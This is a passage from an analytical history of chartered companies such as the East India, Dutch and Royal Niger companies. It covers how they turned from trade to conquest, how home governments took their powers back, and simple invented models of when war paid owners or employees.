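| Year | Duties on the company's own trade | Duties from rivals | Company's trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | £56,310 | £5,114 | About £60,000 |
| 1891 | £75,623 | £9,342 | £51,891 |
| 1892 | £82,592 | £19,328 | £43,167 |

Goldie responded in 1890 by banning imports of spirits above the town of Abutshi, which hurt the Liverpool firms because they bought most of their palm oil with liquor. Protestant missionaries approved of the ban. The next year he doubled the duty on palm oil. In June 1893 he bought out the main Liverpool group with shares and debentures, and the group agreed to keep off the river and stop criticising him in public. From 1894 the company handled all the exports and 99.5 per cent of the imports.

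The Foreign Office knew about this. Anderson admitted in his 1892 memorandum that there were "ways by which rival traders can be discouraged", but he considered this minor compared with Britain's possession of the river.

### Brass and the attack on Akassa

The people of Brass, in the Niger delta, had made their living by carrying palm oil from inland growers to European ships on the coast. Their own land was mostly swamp, and they bought much of their food upriver. The Royal Niger Company's border cut them off from their markets and made them foreigners in the places where they had traded. They could either pay the company's duties, which would have ruined them, or smuggle their goods.

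Smuggling went well while the Liverpool merchants were buying, and exports from Brass rose from £65,500 in 1891–92 to £104,000 the next year. After Goldie's agreement with Liverpool, the company closed the creeks to enforce its monopoly. Men at its customs posts fired on canoes and killed people, and the company seized boats carrying yams and cassava. The people of Brass, like those of Banda, could not feed themselves without trade. By the end of 1894 some of the enslaved people in Brass were starving, and smallpox had broken out.

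Before dawn on 29 January 1895, more than a thousand men from Brass under their new king, Koko, attacked Akassa, the company's headquarters at the mouth of the river. The company's agent-general had ignored a warning. The attackers killed many of the company's African employees in their huts and smashed the workshops. They withdrew when a British mail steamer appeared, which let the Europeans escape. They later said they had no quarrel with the queen. Koko and his followers killed most of their prisoners and ate parts of the bodies in a ritual meant to stop the smallpox. Some Christian chiefs refused to take part and handed 25 captives to the British consulate.

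Goldie expected the navy to "exterminate" Nembe, the capital of Brass. The navy had helped him before, and Davidson's *Papers of the Royal Niger Company* mentions gunboat expeditions against local resistance as early as 1879. In February Rear-Admiral Bedford attacked Nembe and burned villages around it. Five of his officers died. By April Sir Claude Macdonald, who governed the neighbouring British protectorate, was reporting that hundreds of Brass people were dead and that women and children were starving in the bush. He and Bedford refused to go further.

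Macdonald blamed the company. In a private letter he called it the "biggest monopolist of the crowd" and complained that it could offer the growers any price it liked. The government sent Sir John Kirk, a former consul, to investigate. Kirk found most of the charges against both sides true but held neither responsible, because the company had been enforcing rules that the British government had approved. He preferred that the company give up trade and only govern, and he joined its council soon afterwards.

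### The buy-out

The Niger company also wanted to expand upriver, and in early 1897 Goldie led about 500 African soldiers with machine guns against the Muslim states of Nupe and Ilorin, defeating both within weeks. But the company could not hold off France and Germany, which had sent their own officers and troops to the region. The British government revoked the charter in 1899 and took over the territory on 1 January 1900, paying the company £865,000. Kirk had put the company's working capital at £400,000 five years earlier. The company kept its trading business, which later became part of Unilever.

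The Royal Niger Company's shareholders had done well even before the sale. Macdonald put their dividend at 6 or 7 per cent a year, while the South Africa company was paying nothing. Goldie had taken control of a trade that already made money and could profit as soon as other buyers were gone, whereas Rhodes had spent his investors' money in the hope of finding gold.

The two companies also needed different things from the people who lived in their territories. The Niger company wanted growers to keep bringing it palm oil, so it had little reason to take their land, and it directed much of its violence at the Brass traders who competed with it. The South Africa company wanted land, and although it needed African workers, it did not need Lobengula or his kingdom.

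## How home governments took power back from the companies

Britain bought out the Royal Niger Company within a year. It took 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to take control of India from the English East India Company, which made most of its conquests during that time.

### The loan of 1773

The British government wanted a share of Bengal's taxes as soon as it heard about them. In 1767 Parliament let the company keep its new territory in exchange for £400,000 a year. Two years later it extended the bargain and allowed a dividend of up to 12.5 per cent, which came to another £400,000. By 1770 the two payments together were more than twice what was left of Bengal's taxes after local costs. In *The Government of India*, Ilbert (1922) calls the belief in enormous profits "entirely false" and puts the company's debts by then at more than £6 million.

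In June 1772 a London bank failed and credit became scarce across much of Europe. In July the East India Company's directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they needed for the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a loan of at least £1 million could save the company. Parliament lent it £1.4 million at 4 per cent and suspended its yearly payment to the government. Until the company repaid the loan, it could not pay a dividend above 6 per cent, and it had to show the Treasury its accounts every six months.

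According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, North said the Crown would govern better than "Directors incapable of governing", but he left the directors in place. In the Regulating Act, passed the same session, Parliament named Warren Hastings governor-general and appointed four councillors to run Bengal with him for five years. Only the king could remove them, and only at the directors' request. The five decided by majority vote and also supervised Madras and Bombay. The directors had to send ministers copies of political letters from India. Parliament wrote in the preamble, reprinted in Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *India*, that the company's charters had lacked "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses.

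The new council did little to prevent wars. Three of its members opposed Hastings from the start and outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. In 1775 the Bombay government made a treaty with a claimant to the Maratha leadership and went to war for him without asking the council in Calcutta.

### Adam Smith on merchants who rule

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the East India Company would govern badly even if its directors were honest. A ruler of Bengal should want many buyers competing for its goods, because Bengalis would then produce more and pay more tax. A merchant with a monopoly wants to be the only buyer, so that he can buy cheaply, and he prefers to sell a small quantity in Europe at a high price. The company was both ruler and merchant, and Smith thought its directors always put the merchant's interest first.

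He was even more pessimistic about the company's employees. He wrote that they wanted to make a fortune and go home, and that after that they would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country.

### The company's friends in Parliament

Parliament also tried to stop people from buying votes in the company, which Clive had done in 1763. From 1773 a shareholder needed £1,000 of stock to vote, up from £500, and had to have held it for a year. Smith doubted this would help. He thought a rich man would happily buy £1,000 of stock for a say in "the appointment of the plunderers of India", because the jobs he could get for his friends were worth more to him than the dividend.

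The shareholders soon defied Parliament openly. In 1782 the House of Commons called for Hastings's recall after two committees had reported on misgovernment in India. The directors voted to recall him, but the shareholders overruled them and he stayed.

Company men also sat in Parliament. People called those who came home rich "nabobs", a corruption of nawab, and accused them of buying seats. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes a fear that they would form an unbeatable East Indian interest there. About 45 of them had seats in the late 1780s, but they never voted as a bloc. The historian William Dalrymple, quoted by Common Dreams, says that about 40 per cent of members owned company stock and around one in 20 sat on its board. The second figure is too high for any single year in this period, because the company had 24 directors and the House of Commons had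 558 members. Even if every director had held a seat, they would have been only one in 23. The figure may include everyone who served over a longer period.

Distrust of the government also protected the company. In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed handing all the company's affairs to seven commissioners named by Parliament, who would also make every appointment in India. The Commons passed his bill by large majorities. His opponents, including William Pitt, said Fox wanted the jobs for his own party. George III had the House of Lords defeat the bill, and Pitt became prime minister.

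### Pitt's ban on conquest

Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers nearly as much control as Fox had wanted, but left appointments and trade to the directors. A Board of Control, made up of six commissioners, could read all the company's papers and rewrite any letter about government, war or taxes before it went to India. The Board sent secret orders through a committee of up to three directors, who passed them on without telling the other directors. The Crown could recall any official, and the shareholders could no longer reverse a decision the Board had approved.

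Parliament also declared conquest in India to be "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The governor-general needed permission from the directors or their secret committee to start a war, or to make a treaty that committed him to one, unless an enemy had attacked the British or was preparing to. He could also defend, without permission, any ruler the company had already promised to protect.

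That allowed many wars, and every subsidiary alliance gave the company another ruler it could fight to defend. In 1790 Lord Cornwallis went to war with Tipu Sultan after Tipu attacked Travancore, a small state allied to the company. In 1799 Wellesley cited Tipu's dealings with France as grounds for another war against him.

| Period | Main additions to the company's territory |
|---|---|
| 1773–1784 | Benares; Salsette, an island near Bombay |
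| 1784–1813 | Parts of Mysore (1792 and 1799); the Carnatic and half of Awadh (1801); Delhi and coastal Orissa (1803) |
| 1813–1833 | Most of the Peshwa's lands (1818); Assam and two stretches of the Burmese coast (1824–26) |
| 1833–1858 | Sind (1843); the Punjab (1849); Lower Burma (1852); the rest of Awadh (1856) |

Conquest slowed twice. The company fought no major war in India for six years after 1784. In 1805, with the company deep in debt from Wellesley's campaigns, ministers sent Cornwallis back to make peace. The shortage of money probably did more than the ban on conquest to cause the second pause, since the ban had been in force throughout Wellesley's wars.

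Ministers also had less reason to object to a war than Parliament's language suggests, because Indian taxpayers paid for it, including most of the cost of the royal regiments that took part. By the 1830s the directors were sometimes less willing to go to war than ministers were. John Hobhouse, the president of the Board of Control, later told a parliamentary committee that he had ordered the invasion of Afghanistan in 1838 without them. In 1844 the directors recalled Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general who had annexed Sind, although the government wanted to keep him.

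### Burke's case against Hastings

Edmund Burke, a Whig politician, was the leading member of one of the two committees that reported on India and wrote several of its reports. Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book in the London Review of Books, follows the historian P. J. Marshall in saying that Burke thought Britain could govern an empire decently but that the company was failing to. Burke called the company "a state in disguise of a merchant". He believed that it held its powers in trust for the people it governed, and that Parliament had a duty to act when the company abused those powers because Parliament had granted them.

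In 1787 Burke persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The charges included extorting money from the raja of Benares and from the mother and grandmother of the nawab of Awadh, and accepting presents. Hastings answered that he had needed money for wars that saved British India, and that Indian rulers had always made such demands. Burke condemned this second defence as "geographical morality", the idea that an act could be a crime in England but not in Asia.

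The trial opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years. The Lords acquitted Hastings of every charge in April 1795, and the company gave him a pension. When he returned to the Commons in 1813, aged 80, to give evidence for the company, the members stood in his honour. Burke had shown that Parliament could make a former governor-general answer, at great expense to himself, for what he did in India. No later governor-general faced such a trial.

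### The company loses its trade

In 1793 Parliament renewed the company's monopoly for twenty years with little opposition. It also arranged for the Treasury to receive £500,000 a year from India's surplus revenue, but there was never a surplus to pay it from.

The next renewal, in 1813, was much harder for the company. It was asking for financial relief again after Wellesley's wars. Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who now demanded to trade with India. The directors replied that the company needed the profits of its monopoly to pay for governing. But Ilbert notes that, because of how they had kept the accounts, nobody could tell whether the trade made any profit apart from the tax revenue. Everyone agreed that the company made money on tea, so Parliament let it keep the tea trade and its monopoly in China, but opened the rest of the trade with India to all British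 merchants. Parliament also recorded the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the company's territory and gave the Crown a veto over the directors' choice of governor-general.

An Independent Institute review of Phillips and Sharman's book partly credits economists who attacked monopolies for the decline of such companies. Smith's arguments probably helped in 1813. But they had been in print for seventeen years when Parliament renewed the monopoly in 1793, so the merchants' demands and the company's debts seem to have mattered more.

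In 1833 Parliament told the company to close its remaining commercial business. Macaulay, then secretary to the Board of Control, thought the company's rule very strange but defended the plan to let it govern India for another twenty years in trust for the Crown. Ilbert explains that its shareholders would receive 10.5 per cent a year, or £630,000, out of Indian taxes.

The company now had no goods to buy cheaply, and its shareholders received the same dividend whether or not it annexed a province. It still annexed Sind, the Punjab and Awadh. Smith's conflict between merchant and sovereign therefore explains the misgovernment of Bengal much better than it explains these later conquests.

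### The takeover of 1858

When Parliament renewed the company's powers in 1853, it set no end date, so it could take India from the company at any time. It also cut the number of directors to 18 and let the Crown appoint six of them. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers in northern India mutinied, and the revolt spread to much of the population, especially in Awadh. British troops suppressed it with great violence.

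The Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territory, taxes and armed forces to the Crown. A secretary of state in the cabinet replaced both the Board of Control and the directors. In November Queen Victoria declared that she wanted no more territory in India. Her governments mostly kept to this in dealing with the remaining Indian princes, though Britain conquered the rest of Burma in 1885.

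### How the Dutch company ended

In Colley's view, the Dutch company had been in decline since the 1720s. A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 ruined it. It lost ships and cargoes, could not get its goods home, and survived on loans that the Dutch government guaranteed. In 1795 a French army invaded the Netherlands and a revolutionary government took power. The new government replaced the company's directors in 1796 and let its charter run out at the end of 1799. It took over the company's lands along with debts of well over 100 million guilders, more than fifteen times what investors had originally put in.

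Each government gained control of a company that could no longer pay its bills. But the English company still had Bengal's tax revenue and repaid its loan by 1778, so Parliament could take its powers away one at a time. The Dutch state took over everything within a few years, and in the nineteenth century it conquered far more of Indonesia than the company had ever held.

### Which levers worked

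Debt gave the British government its best opportunities to take back power. According to the review of Phillips and Sharman's book in Connections, paying for conquest left the English company dependent on Parliament, which could then interfere in ways unthinkable a century earlier. Ilbert suggests that when a chartered company takes on a large territory, its government soon has to accept financial responsibility and then control. This fits the English company, which applied for help within seven years of receiving the diwani. It fits the British South Africa Company less well, because its shareholders paid to govern its territory for more than thirty years, although Britain had to send troops in 1896.

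Regular charter renewals let Parliament renegotiate the East India Company's terms. This opportunity alone achieved little, as the quiet renewal of 1793 shows. It mattered in 1813 because a powerful group of merchants wanted the company's trade.

The law worked well against the company in London but much less well against individuals who had served in India. The directors and most of the shareholders lived in Britain, so they could hardly ignore an Act that limited their dividend or let ministers rewrite their letters. In 1784 Parliament also created a special court to try crimes committed in India, and required returning employees to declare on oath how much property they had brought home. The court seems never to have tried anybody, and Parliament dropped the requirement to declare property after two years.

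The British government never had to fight the East India Company. In 1788 the Board of Control sent four royal regiments to India and charged the company for them, although the directors had not asked for troops. Pitt admitted that he wanted the whole army there to belong to the king. By 1813 the company had to pay for up to 20,000 royal soldiers. Its own army was still far larger, but its officers were mostly British, with families and property at home, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea route to India. The nearest thing to armed resistance came in 1859, when the company's European soldiers protested at being moved into the Crown's service without a new enlistment bonus. About 10,000 took a discharge and went home.

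### Dalrymple's comparison with technology companies

Dalrymple applied this history to the largest American technology companies in a *New York Times* essay of 28 August 2026. As Common Dreams reports, he argued that they are gathering similar unchecked power and spending heavily to influence politicians. He conceded that they have no armies, but pointed out that in June 2025 the US Army made senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Dalrymple sees the takeover of 1858 as evidence that "states can master corporations", even ones with private armies. He thinks governments still have the means to do it but lack "the political nerve".

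The history supports his view of what a state can do, but it also suggests that a state may take a long time to do it. By 1858 ministers had controlled the company's wars for seventy years and had used that control to conquer more of India. They removed the company from power only after they had nearly lost northern India to a rebellion.

Phillips and Sharman had already objected to this kind of comparison in their 2020 book, arguing that states now keep organised violence to themselves and that no company could own "private aircraft carriers" or armoured divisions. If so, a technology company is a different kind of organisation from the English company, and its power needs different remedies. Colley, writing about the Chinese firm Huawei, countered that a company doesn't need its own weapons if it controls the technology that other people's weapons depend on.

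## Which conditions turned trade into conquest

Five of the cases so far ended in conquest. In the other three, a company with an armed fleet or forts traded for generations without conquering anyone.

| Case | Means of force | Strength and unity of the host | Local soldiers and financiers | Revenue to be had from rule | Employees who gained personally from war | Rival companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
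| Dutch company, Banda, 1609–1621 | Sixteen warships and nearly 1,000 soldiers by 1621 | Weak; two rival confederations | Neither mattered much | The world's nutmeg and mace | Some; former soldiers got farmland | English company | Conquest |
| English company, Mughal India, 1608–1690 | Strong at sea; a few hundred soldiers in Bengal | Strong; one emperor | Little help; many soldiers deserted at Bombay | Large, but out of reach | Little sign of it | Portuguese, Dutch, unlicensed English merchants | Defeat, then trade by permission |
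| Dutch company, Japan, from 1609 | Strong at sea; nothing ashore | Strong; one shogun | None | Silver, but out of reach | None | Portuguese until 1639 | Trade on the shogun's terms |
| English company, Bengal, 1756–1765 | 3,000 men at Plassey, 7,000 at Buxar | Rich, with a divided court | Sepoys; the Jagat Seths | £2–4 million a year | Yes; about £2 million in gifts | French company | Conquest |
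| English company, rest of India, 1746–1856 | About 150,000 troops by 1805 | Several strong states, often at war with each other | Sepoys; Indian lenders | Land tax and subsidies | Yes; men who lent to Indian rulers | French company at first | Conquest and cession |
| Hudson's Bay Company, 1670–1870 | Forts with small crews | Many separate peoples, thinly spread | None | Almost none | None | French traders; North West Company | Trade without conquest |
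| South Africa company, 1889–1897 | 700 volunteers with machine guns | One strong kingdom with hostile neighbours | About 1,000 Tswana soldiers | Land, and gold that mostly wasn't there | Yes; farms, gold claims and cattle | None, but Portugal claimed the area | Conquest |
| Niger company, 1886–1900 | 500 soldiers with machine guns; help from the navy | Small states in the delta, larger ones upriver | African soldiers | Customs duties and a palm-oil monopoly | Little sign of it | Liverpool and French firms | Conquest |

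### What the conquests had in common

In all five conquests, the company could beat the host's army. The land also offered, or seemed to offer, an income the company could keep collecting after it had beaten the owners. On Banda this was the nutmeg crop, in India the land tax, and on the Niger the palm oil trade. The South Africa company fought because it expected to find gold, though it turned out to be wrong.

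To turn from trade to conquest, a company needed both wealth it could tax and rulers it could defeat. Mughal India and Japan were rich, but their rulers had armies far too large for a company to defeat. Around Hudson Bay nobody had such an army, but there was almost nothing to tax, and attacking the hunters would have cut off the Hudson's Bay Company's supply of furs.

The East India Company's two wars in Bengal come closest to a controlled comparison. The company quarrelled with a nawab over customs duties in both 1686 and 1756, but it lost the first war and won the second. By the second war, no emperor could send help from Delhi, the nawab's own generals and bankers wanted to replace him, and the company had better infantry.

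Local allies mattered wherever the territory was large. A company conquered without much local help only on Banda, where a fleet could surround each island. A society did not have to be divided to lose, since the Ndebele kingdom was fairly united, but it had neighboring enemies who readily joined the company against it.

Companies faced rivals in nearly every case in the table, including the peaceful ones. English competition on Banda made the Dutch company more determined to use force, while French competition on Hudson Bay led the Hudson's Bay Company to pay more for furs. Competition seems to have pushed companies to secure their supplies, and how they did so depended on whether they could force suppliers to sell.

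Personal profit from war was common, but conquest did not require it. The Dutch directors ordered the conquest of Banda themselves, and Goldie was willing to fight on the Niger without persuasion from his employees.

Even when both conditions were present, conquest did not always follow. After Buxar, the English company could have kept Awadh, but Clive gave it back for cash.

### Companies that supplied their own protection

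The economic historian Frederic Lane treated protection as a business cost, like freight. A merchant could pay someone else for it, through tolls, escorts or bribes, or arm his own ships. If he spent less on it than his competitors did, he kept the difference as extra profit. According to Roy's *Origins of Colonialism* (2025), by 1950 protection was the only function of government that Lane stressed in early colonial enterprise. Niels Steensgaard applied the idea to the English and Dutch companies. His book *The Asian Trade Revolution* (1975) examines how they broke the Portuguese monopoly on Asian trade.

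This explains the second column of the table well. Companies with their own soldiers and ships could plan for the expense and add it to the price of pepper. This explains the last column much less well. The Dutch company sent the same kind of armed ships to Banda and Nagasaki, but at Nagasaki it handed over the ships' guns on arrival.

The theory also suggests that a company should stop buying force once the next soldier costs more than he saves. Several companies bought far more than that. Phillips and Sharman write that for most of the eighteenth century the Dutch company spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade. They also describe companies running what amounted to a protection racket, using force to attack competitors and enforce monopolies. Coen saw no clear line between the two uses of force, and wrote that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained".

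The theory leaves out another temptation for a company with its own army. The company had to pay its soldiers even in peacetime, so it had a reason to find them work that brought in money. Dupleix and the English company both did this in India.

### When informal influence fails

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), Gallagher and Robinson tried to explain why Victorian Britain kept annexing territory while its ministers complained about the expense. They argued that Britain wanted secure conditions for trade and did not much care who provided them. Britain used its power where a local government failed to provide those conditions and was weak enough to coerce. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

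The best example in "The Imperialism of Free Trade" of Britain controlling a region without ruling it is Latin America. By 1913 British investors had £999 million there, over a quarter of their total foreign investment. Local landowners and merchants who lived by exporting to Britain kept conditions safe for trade, so Britain rarely had to intervene.

The theory fits Awadh almost exactly. For decades the company got what it wanted through a nawab who paid for its troops, and it annexed the country in stages as his government decayed. Gallagher and Robinson noticed that this kind of influence could wear down the local government it relied on. The same thing happened in Egypt. Britain invaded in 1882 to restore a friendly ruler and then leave, but it damaged his government so much that it had to stay. The prime minister, William Gladstone, remarked, "We have done our Egyptian business and we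 are an Egyptian government."

The need for safe trading conditions does not explain the conquests of Bengal and Banda well. A company that wanted only safe conditions would have welcomed Mir Qasim's decision to abolish customs duties for everybody, but the East India Company's employees went to war to keep their advantage over Indian merchants. In Banda, the Dutch company could buy nutmeg before it sent any troops, and it wanted to stop everyone else from buying it.

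Gallagher and Robinson would probably accept both exceptions. They contrasted free-trade Britain with older powers that had used political possession to get a monopoly. So their theory works best for the nineteenth century, and for governments more than for companies. They saw even the charters of the 1880s as a way for ministers to put off ruling African territory directly. *Informal Empire* reports that historians still start from their essay, although scholars influenced by postcolonial and cultural studies have challenged it.

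### The unstable frontier

In *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), the historian John S. Galbraith proposed a different reason why an empire might grow against its government's wishes. British governments of the period wanted colonies to pay their own way and saw no profit in more of them. But a governor with a disorderly border faced raids, refugees and interrupted trade. He could stop the trouble by annexing the land across the border, which gave him a new border with new disorder beyond it.

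This account describes the English company's later growth in India quite well, and it fits the fighting near Fort Victoria in 1893. It can't explain how a company got its first territory. In 1756 the English in Bengal had little land to defend, the Dutch had no frontier on Banda until they created one, and Rhodes was discussing an invasion before he had any settlers the Ndebele could raid.

Disorder in a neighboring state did not always lead to annexation either. In 1821 Siam attacked Kedah, a Malay state. The English company paid Kedah's sultan yearly for the island of Penang, but it refused to help him.

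Galbraith's examples also make it hard to separate frontier disorder from ambition. He mentions the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden, who blamed a war in Burma on Commodore Lambert, a naval officer whom he accused of disobeying the governor-general's instructions. If Cobden was right, Lambert himself made the frontier less stable.

### Conquests that nobody at home ordered

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson counted how often men like Lambert enlarged empires. He looked for every case since 1816 in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion and meant to keep it. He called a case inadvertent if people on the spot planned and carried it out without permission from leaders in the capital, and he required one primary source or two secondary sources as evidence of this.

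Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22 per cent) began without permission. Twenty of the 55 were British, and about half of the British cases involved chartered companies. They include the English company's gains in Sind, the Punjab and Lower Burma, as well as Rhodesia and Nigeria.

| Circumstances | Share of acquisitions that began without permission |
|---|---|
| No telegraph station in the territory | 38% (45 of 120) |
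| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% (10 of 131) |
| Little risk of trouble with another strong state | 32% |
| Considerable risk of such trouble | 9% |

The telegraph still made a difference of about 23 percentage points after Anderson controlled for distance, date and several other factors. Risk made a difference of 14 points, but that result loses statistical significance when he controls for Africa. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to expand this way, and so were states with strong and weak institutions.

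This is the best evidence that slow communication made conquest more likely when agents abroad wanted it and their superiors did not. But *Inadvertent Expansion* leaves out seizures that leaders in the capital refused to accept, because these rarely left much of a record. In the 1770s, for example, the directors ordered Tanjore returned, and the figures would miss similar reversals in later periods too. So the true number of attempts must be higher than 55, and nobody knows what share of them succeeded.

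The classification also groups acquisitions that a company's leaders wanted with ones they did not know about. Rhodesia counts as unauthorised because ministers in London had not approved the acquisition in advance, but they had chartered the company a year earlier, and Rhodes, who ran it, wanted the territory. In Bengal in 1757, the East India Company's directors did not know what their employees were doing.

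Anderson's data begin too late to include Bengal or Banda. The conquest of Banda would have counted as intentional, and so would the war of 1686, which the directors planned in London. Slow letters therefore explain some of these wars but not others. In 75 of Anderson's cases, the government itself ordered the expansion even though the territory had no telegraph.

### Why the two sides did not make a deal

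*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and either can choose to fight. A war would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning the full $100. On average, each side would gain $30 from a war ($50 in winnings minus the $20 cost), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the shares a and b of what is at stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

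Fearon found three reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a settlement. They may have private information about their strength and good reason to lie about it. They may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Or the thing they want may be impossible to divide, though he doubted this happened often.

Private information helps explain the war of 1686, when the directors badly overestimated their chances. Bluffs like Charnock's at Hijili also paid off, which made honest signals hard to believe. But hidden strength does not explain the war of 1893, because Lobengula already knew what European guns could do.

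An inability to make credible promises explains more of the cases in the table. The Bandanese could not credibly promise to sell only to the Dutch, because each seller would gain from secretly selling to someone else. The English company could not credibly promise Awadh that it would never ask for more money, because it already had troops there to back its demands. In Calcutta, a nawab who let the English strengthen their fort would have less power to refuse their next demand, so he had a reason to attack before they finished.

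Fearon emphasises that countries have no court above them to enforce their agreements. In Japan, the shogun acted as something like that court, and he made the Dutch company pay for attacking a Chinese junk hundreds of miles away. A strong host kept the peace partly by making a company's promises believable, since everyone knew the host would punish the company for breaking them.

Indivisible stakes seem to explain the least. Only one man could be nawab, but Siraj ud-Daulah could have kept the throne and paid the company more. Nutmeg seems harder to divide, because nine tenths of the crop was worth much less than nine tenths of a monopoly, but the Dutch could have offered a price high enough to buy all of it. They would still have had to make sure that nobody sold a few sacks to the English, so this was another case where the problem was getting people to keep their promises.

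Fearon assumed that whoever decides on war also suffers its losses. He set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the gains while others suffer the losses, although he thought these cases very important in practice. The history of chartered companies includes several of them.

### When conquest pays the owners

A small model can show when a war is worth fighting for a company's owners. All the numbers here are invented.

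Let T be the yearly profit from trade, R the yearly tax revenue that conquest would bring, and C the yearly cost of ruling. The company pays the cost of the war, F, whether it wins or loses, and its chance of winning is p. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the owners value money next year than money now. At a rate of 10 per cent, £100,000 a year for ever is worth £100,000 ÷ 0.1, or £1 million, today.

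The model assumes that defeat ends the trade. Conquest then pays the owners if

p(T + R − C)/r − F > T/r

The left side is what they can expect from war, and the right side is what peaceful trade is worth. As long as T + R − C is positive, this is the same as

p > (T + rF)/(T + R − C)

A hypothetical company earns £100,000 a year from trade. Conquest would add £300,000 a year in taxes but cost £200,000 a year in soldiers and officials, so a victorious company would earn £200,000 a year in total. The war would cost £500,000, equivalent to £50,000 a year at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If defeat would end the company's trade, war pays only when the chance of winning is above 150 ÷ 200, or 75 per cent. The next table changes each number in turn.

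| Invented case (£ thousand) | T | R | C | F | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 75% |
| Rich farmland | 100 | 800 | 400 | 500 | 30% |
| Thinly peopled forest | 100 | 20 | 60 | 500 | Never pays |
| More profitable trade | 400 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 90% |
| Local ruler pays for the war | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| Ruling costs more than expected | 100 | 300 | 280 | 500 | Never pays |

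Even a war that a company is certain to win is profitable only if the surplus from ruling, R − C, is larger than rF, the yearly interest on the cost of the war. The Hudson's Bay Company could not have met that condition with any army. In the starting case, the surplus is £100,000 and the interest is £50,000, so certain victory would be profitable. If C rises by £80,000, the surplus falls to £20,000 and no longer covers the interest. Clive's forecast for Bengal was wrong by far more than £80,000, though Bengal's taxes were also much larger than those in the starting case.

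A profitable trade makes owners more cautious about war because they have more to lose. In the table, quadrupling the trade raises the chance of winning they need from 75 to 90 per cent. This supports the idea that commerce encourages peace, but this restraint disappears if the host becomes so weak that the company is nearly sure to win.

The assumption that defeat ends the trade also makes a large difference. Aurangzeb let the English return to business after he had beaten them. If owners expect this, they compare only the surplus with the cost of the war, so they need p > rF/(R − C), which is 50 per cent instead of 75 in the starting case. Roy's newer book gives a reason the English company might have expected to survive a defeat. Its ports had food, money and access to the sea, so it recovered quickly after losing several battles against Mysore and the Marathas. An inland ruler who lost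 a war could lose the taxes that paid for his army.

Rivals also lower the chance of success a company needs for conquest to be worth more than peace. If the company expects to lose half its trade to a competitor unless it conquers the territory, peace is worth only £500,000, and the chance it needs again falls to 50 per cent.

Some owners did decide that a war was not worth it. From 1630, the Dutch West India Company, which worked in the Atlantic, took half of Brazil from the Portuguese. Phillips and Sharman say the struggle cost more than all the company's profits. The company lost the territory by 1653, largely because powerful directors and shareholders in Amsterdam had concluded that peace would be more profitable.

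The model includes only the owners' interests. F is the war's cost to the company, and the formula has no term for the people killed on the other side.

### When it pays an employee instead

Now suppose the chance of winning in the starting case is 60 per cent. The owners would refuse to fight, because war would be worth £700,000 to them (0.6 × £2 million − £500,000) and peace would be worth £1 million.

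The employee on the spot faces different payoffs. His job and private trade are worth £20,000 to him in total, and he loses both if the company is defeated. If it wins, he keeps them and the new ruler gives him £100,000. Either way, the fighting interrupts his private trade and costs him £5,000, a hundredth of what the war costs the company. With a 0.6 chance of victory, war is worth 0.6 × £120,000 − £5,000, or £67,000, to him. Peace is worth £20,000, so he chooses war.

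He would fight if his chance of winning were above about 21 per cent, while the owners would need a 75 per cent chance. A rough calculation for Clive before Plassey gave a similar gap.

An effective ban on gifts would solve this. Without the £100,000 gift, he could not gain even if victory were certain, because he would keep what he already had and lose £5,000. The directors' ban of 1764 failed at first because the councillors in Calcutta put off signing it. The British government later tried something similar in Malaya. Galbraith records that it required a man named Davidson to give up his interest in mining concessions before he became adviser to the ruler of Selangor.

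Giving the employee shares in the company would work much less well. The war costs the owners £300,000 on average and earns him £47,000, so he would need to own about 16 per cent of the company before his losses as a shareholder outweighed his gain.

Such an employee can also make a bargain impossible. In Fearon's example, suppose the man negotiating for one side pays none of the $20 cost of war and would receive a $60 present for winning. If he also values his company's share as his own, fighting is worth $80 to him (half of $100 plus half of $60). The other side can expect $30 from a war, so it will give up no more than $70, and no division of the money satisfies both.

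The host ruler could offer the employee a present of his own, as Siraj ud-Daulah might have tried with Clive. But Mir Jafar could promise Clive the contents of Siraj's treasury, and Siraj could match that only by giving away everything he had.

Once a war is won, the owners have already spent the £500,000. If they keep the territory, they have an income worth £2 million. If they hand it back, they have their old trade, worth £1 million. Even owners who would have forbidden the war now have good reason to keep what it gained. Anderson's governments faced a similar choice after their agents had taken something without asking, and the English company's shareholders faced one too in 1766, when they raised their own dividend. Roy cites the historian P. J. Marshall's finding that mainstream opinion in British politics condemned conquest as bad for a trading company for at least thirty years after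 Plassey, but the company never gave Bengal back in that time.

### How far eight cases can go

The eight rows cover only five companies, and three of the rows are about the English company, whose officials learned from one war to the next. The subsidiary alliances in Awadh and Hyderabad were versions of the same policy, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

Famous companies are also over-represented. Conquerors left large archives and attracted many historians, while a small firm that only traded and closed after thirty years may have left almost no records. Denmark's East India company, founded in 1616, never had much money and soon depended on its king. A full list of chartered companies would include many more like it, and the share that turned to conquest would probably be lower than five in eight.

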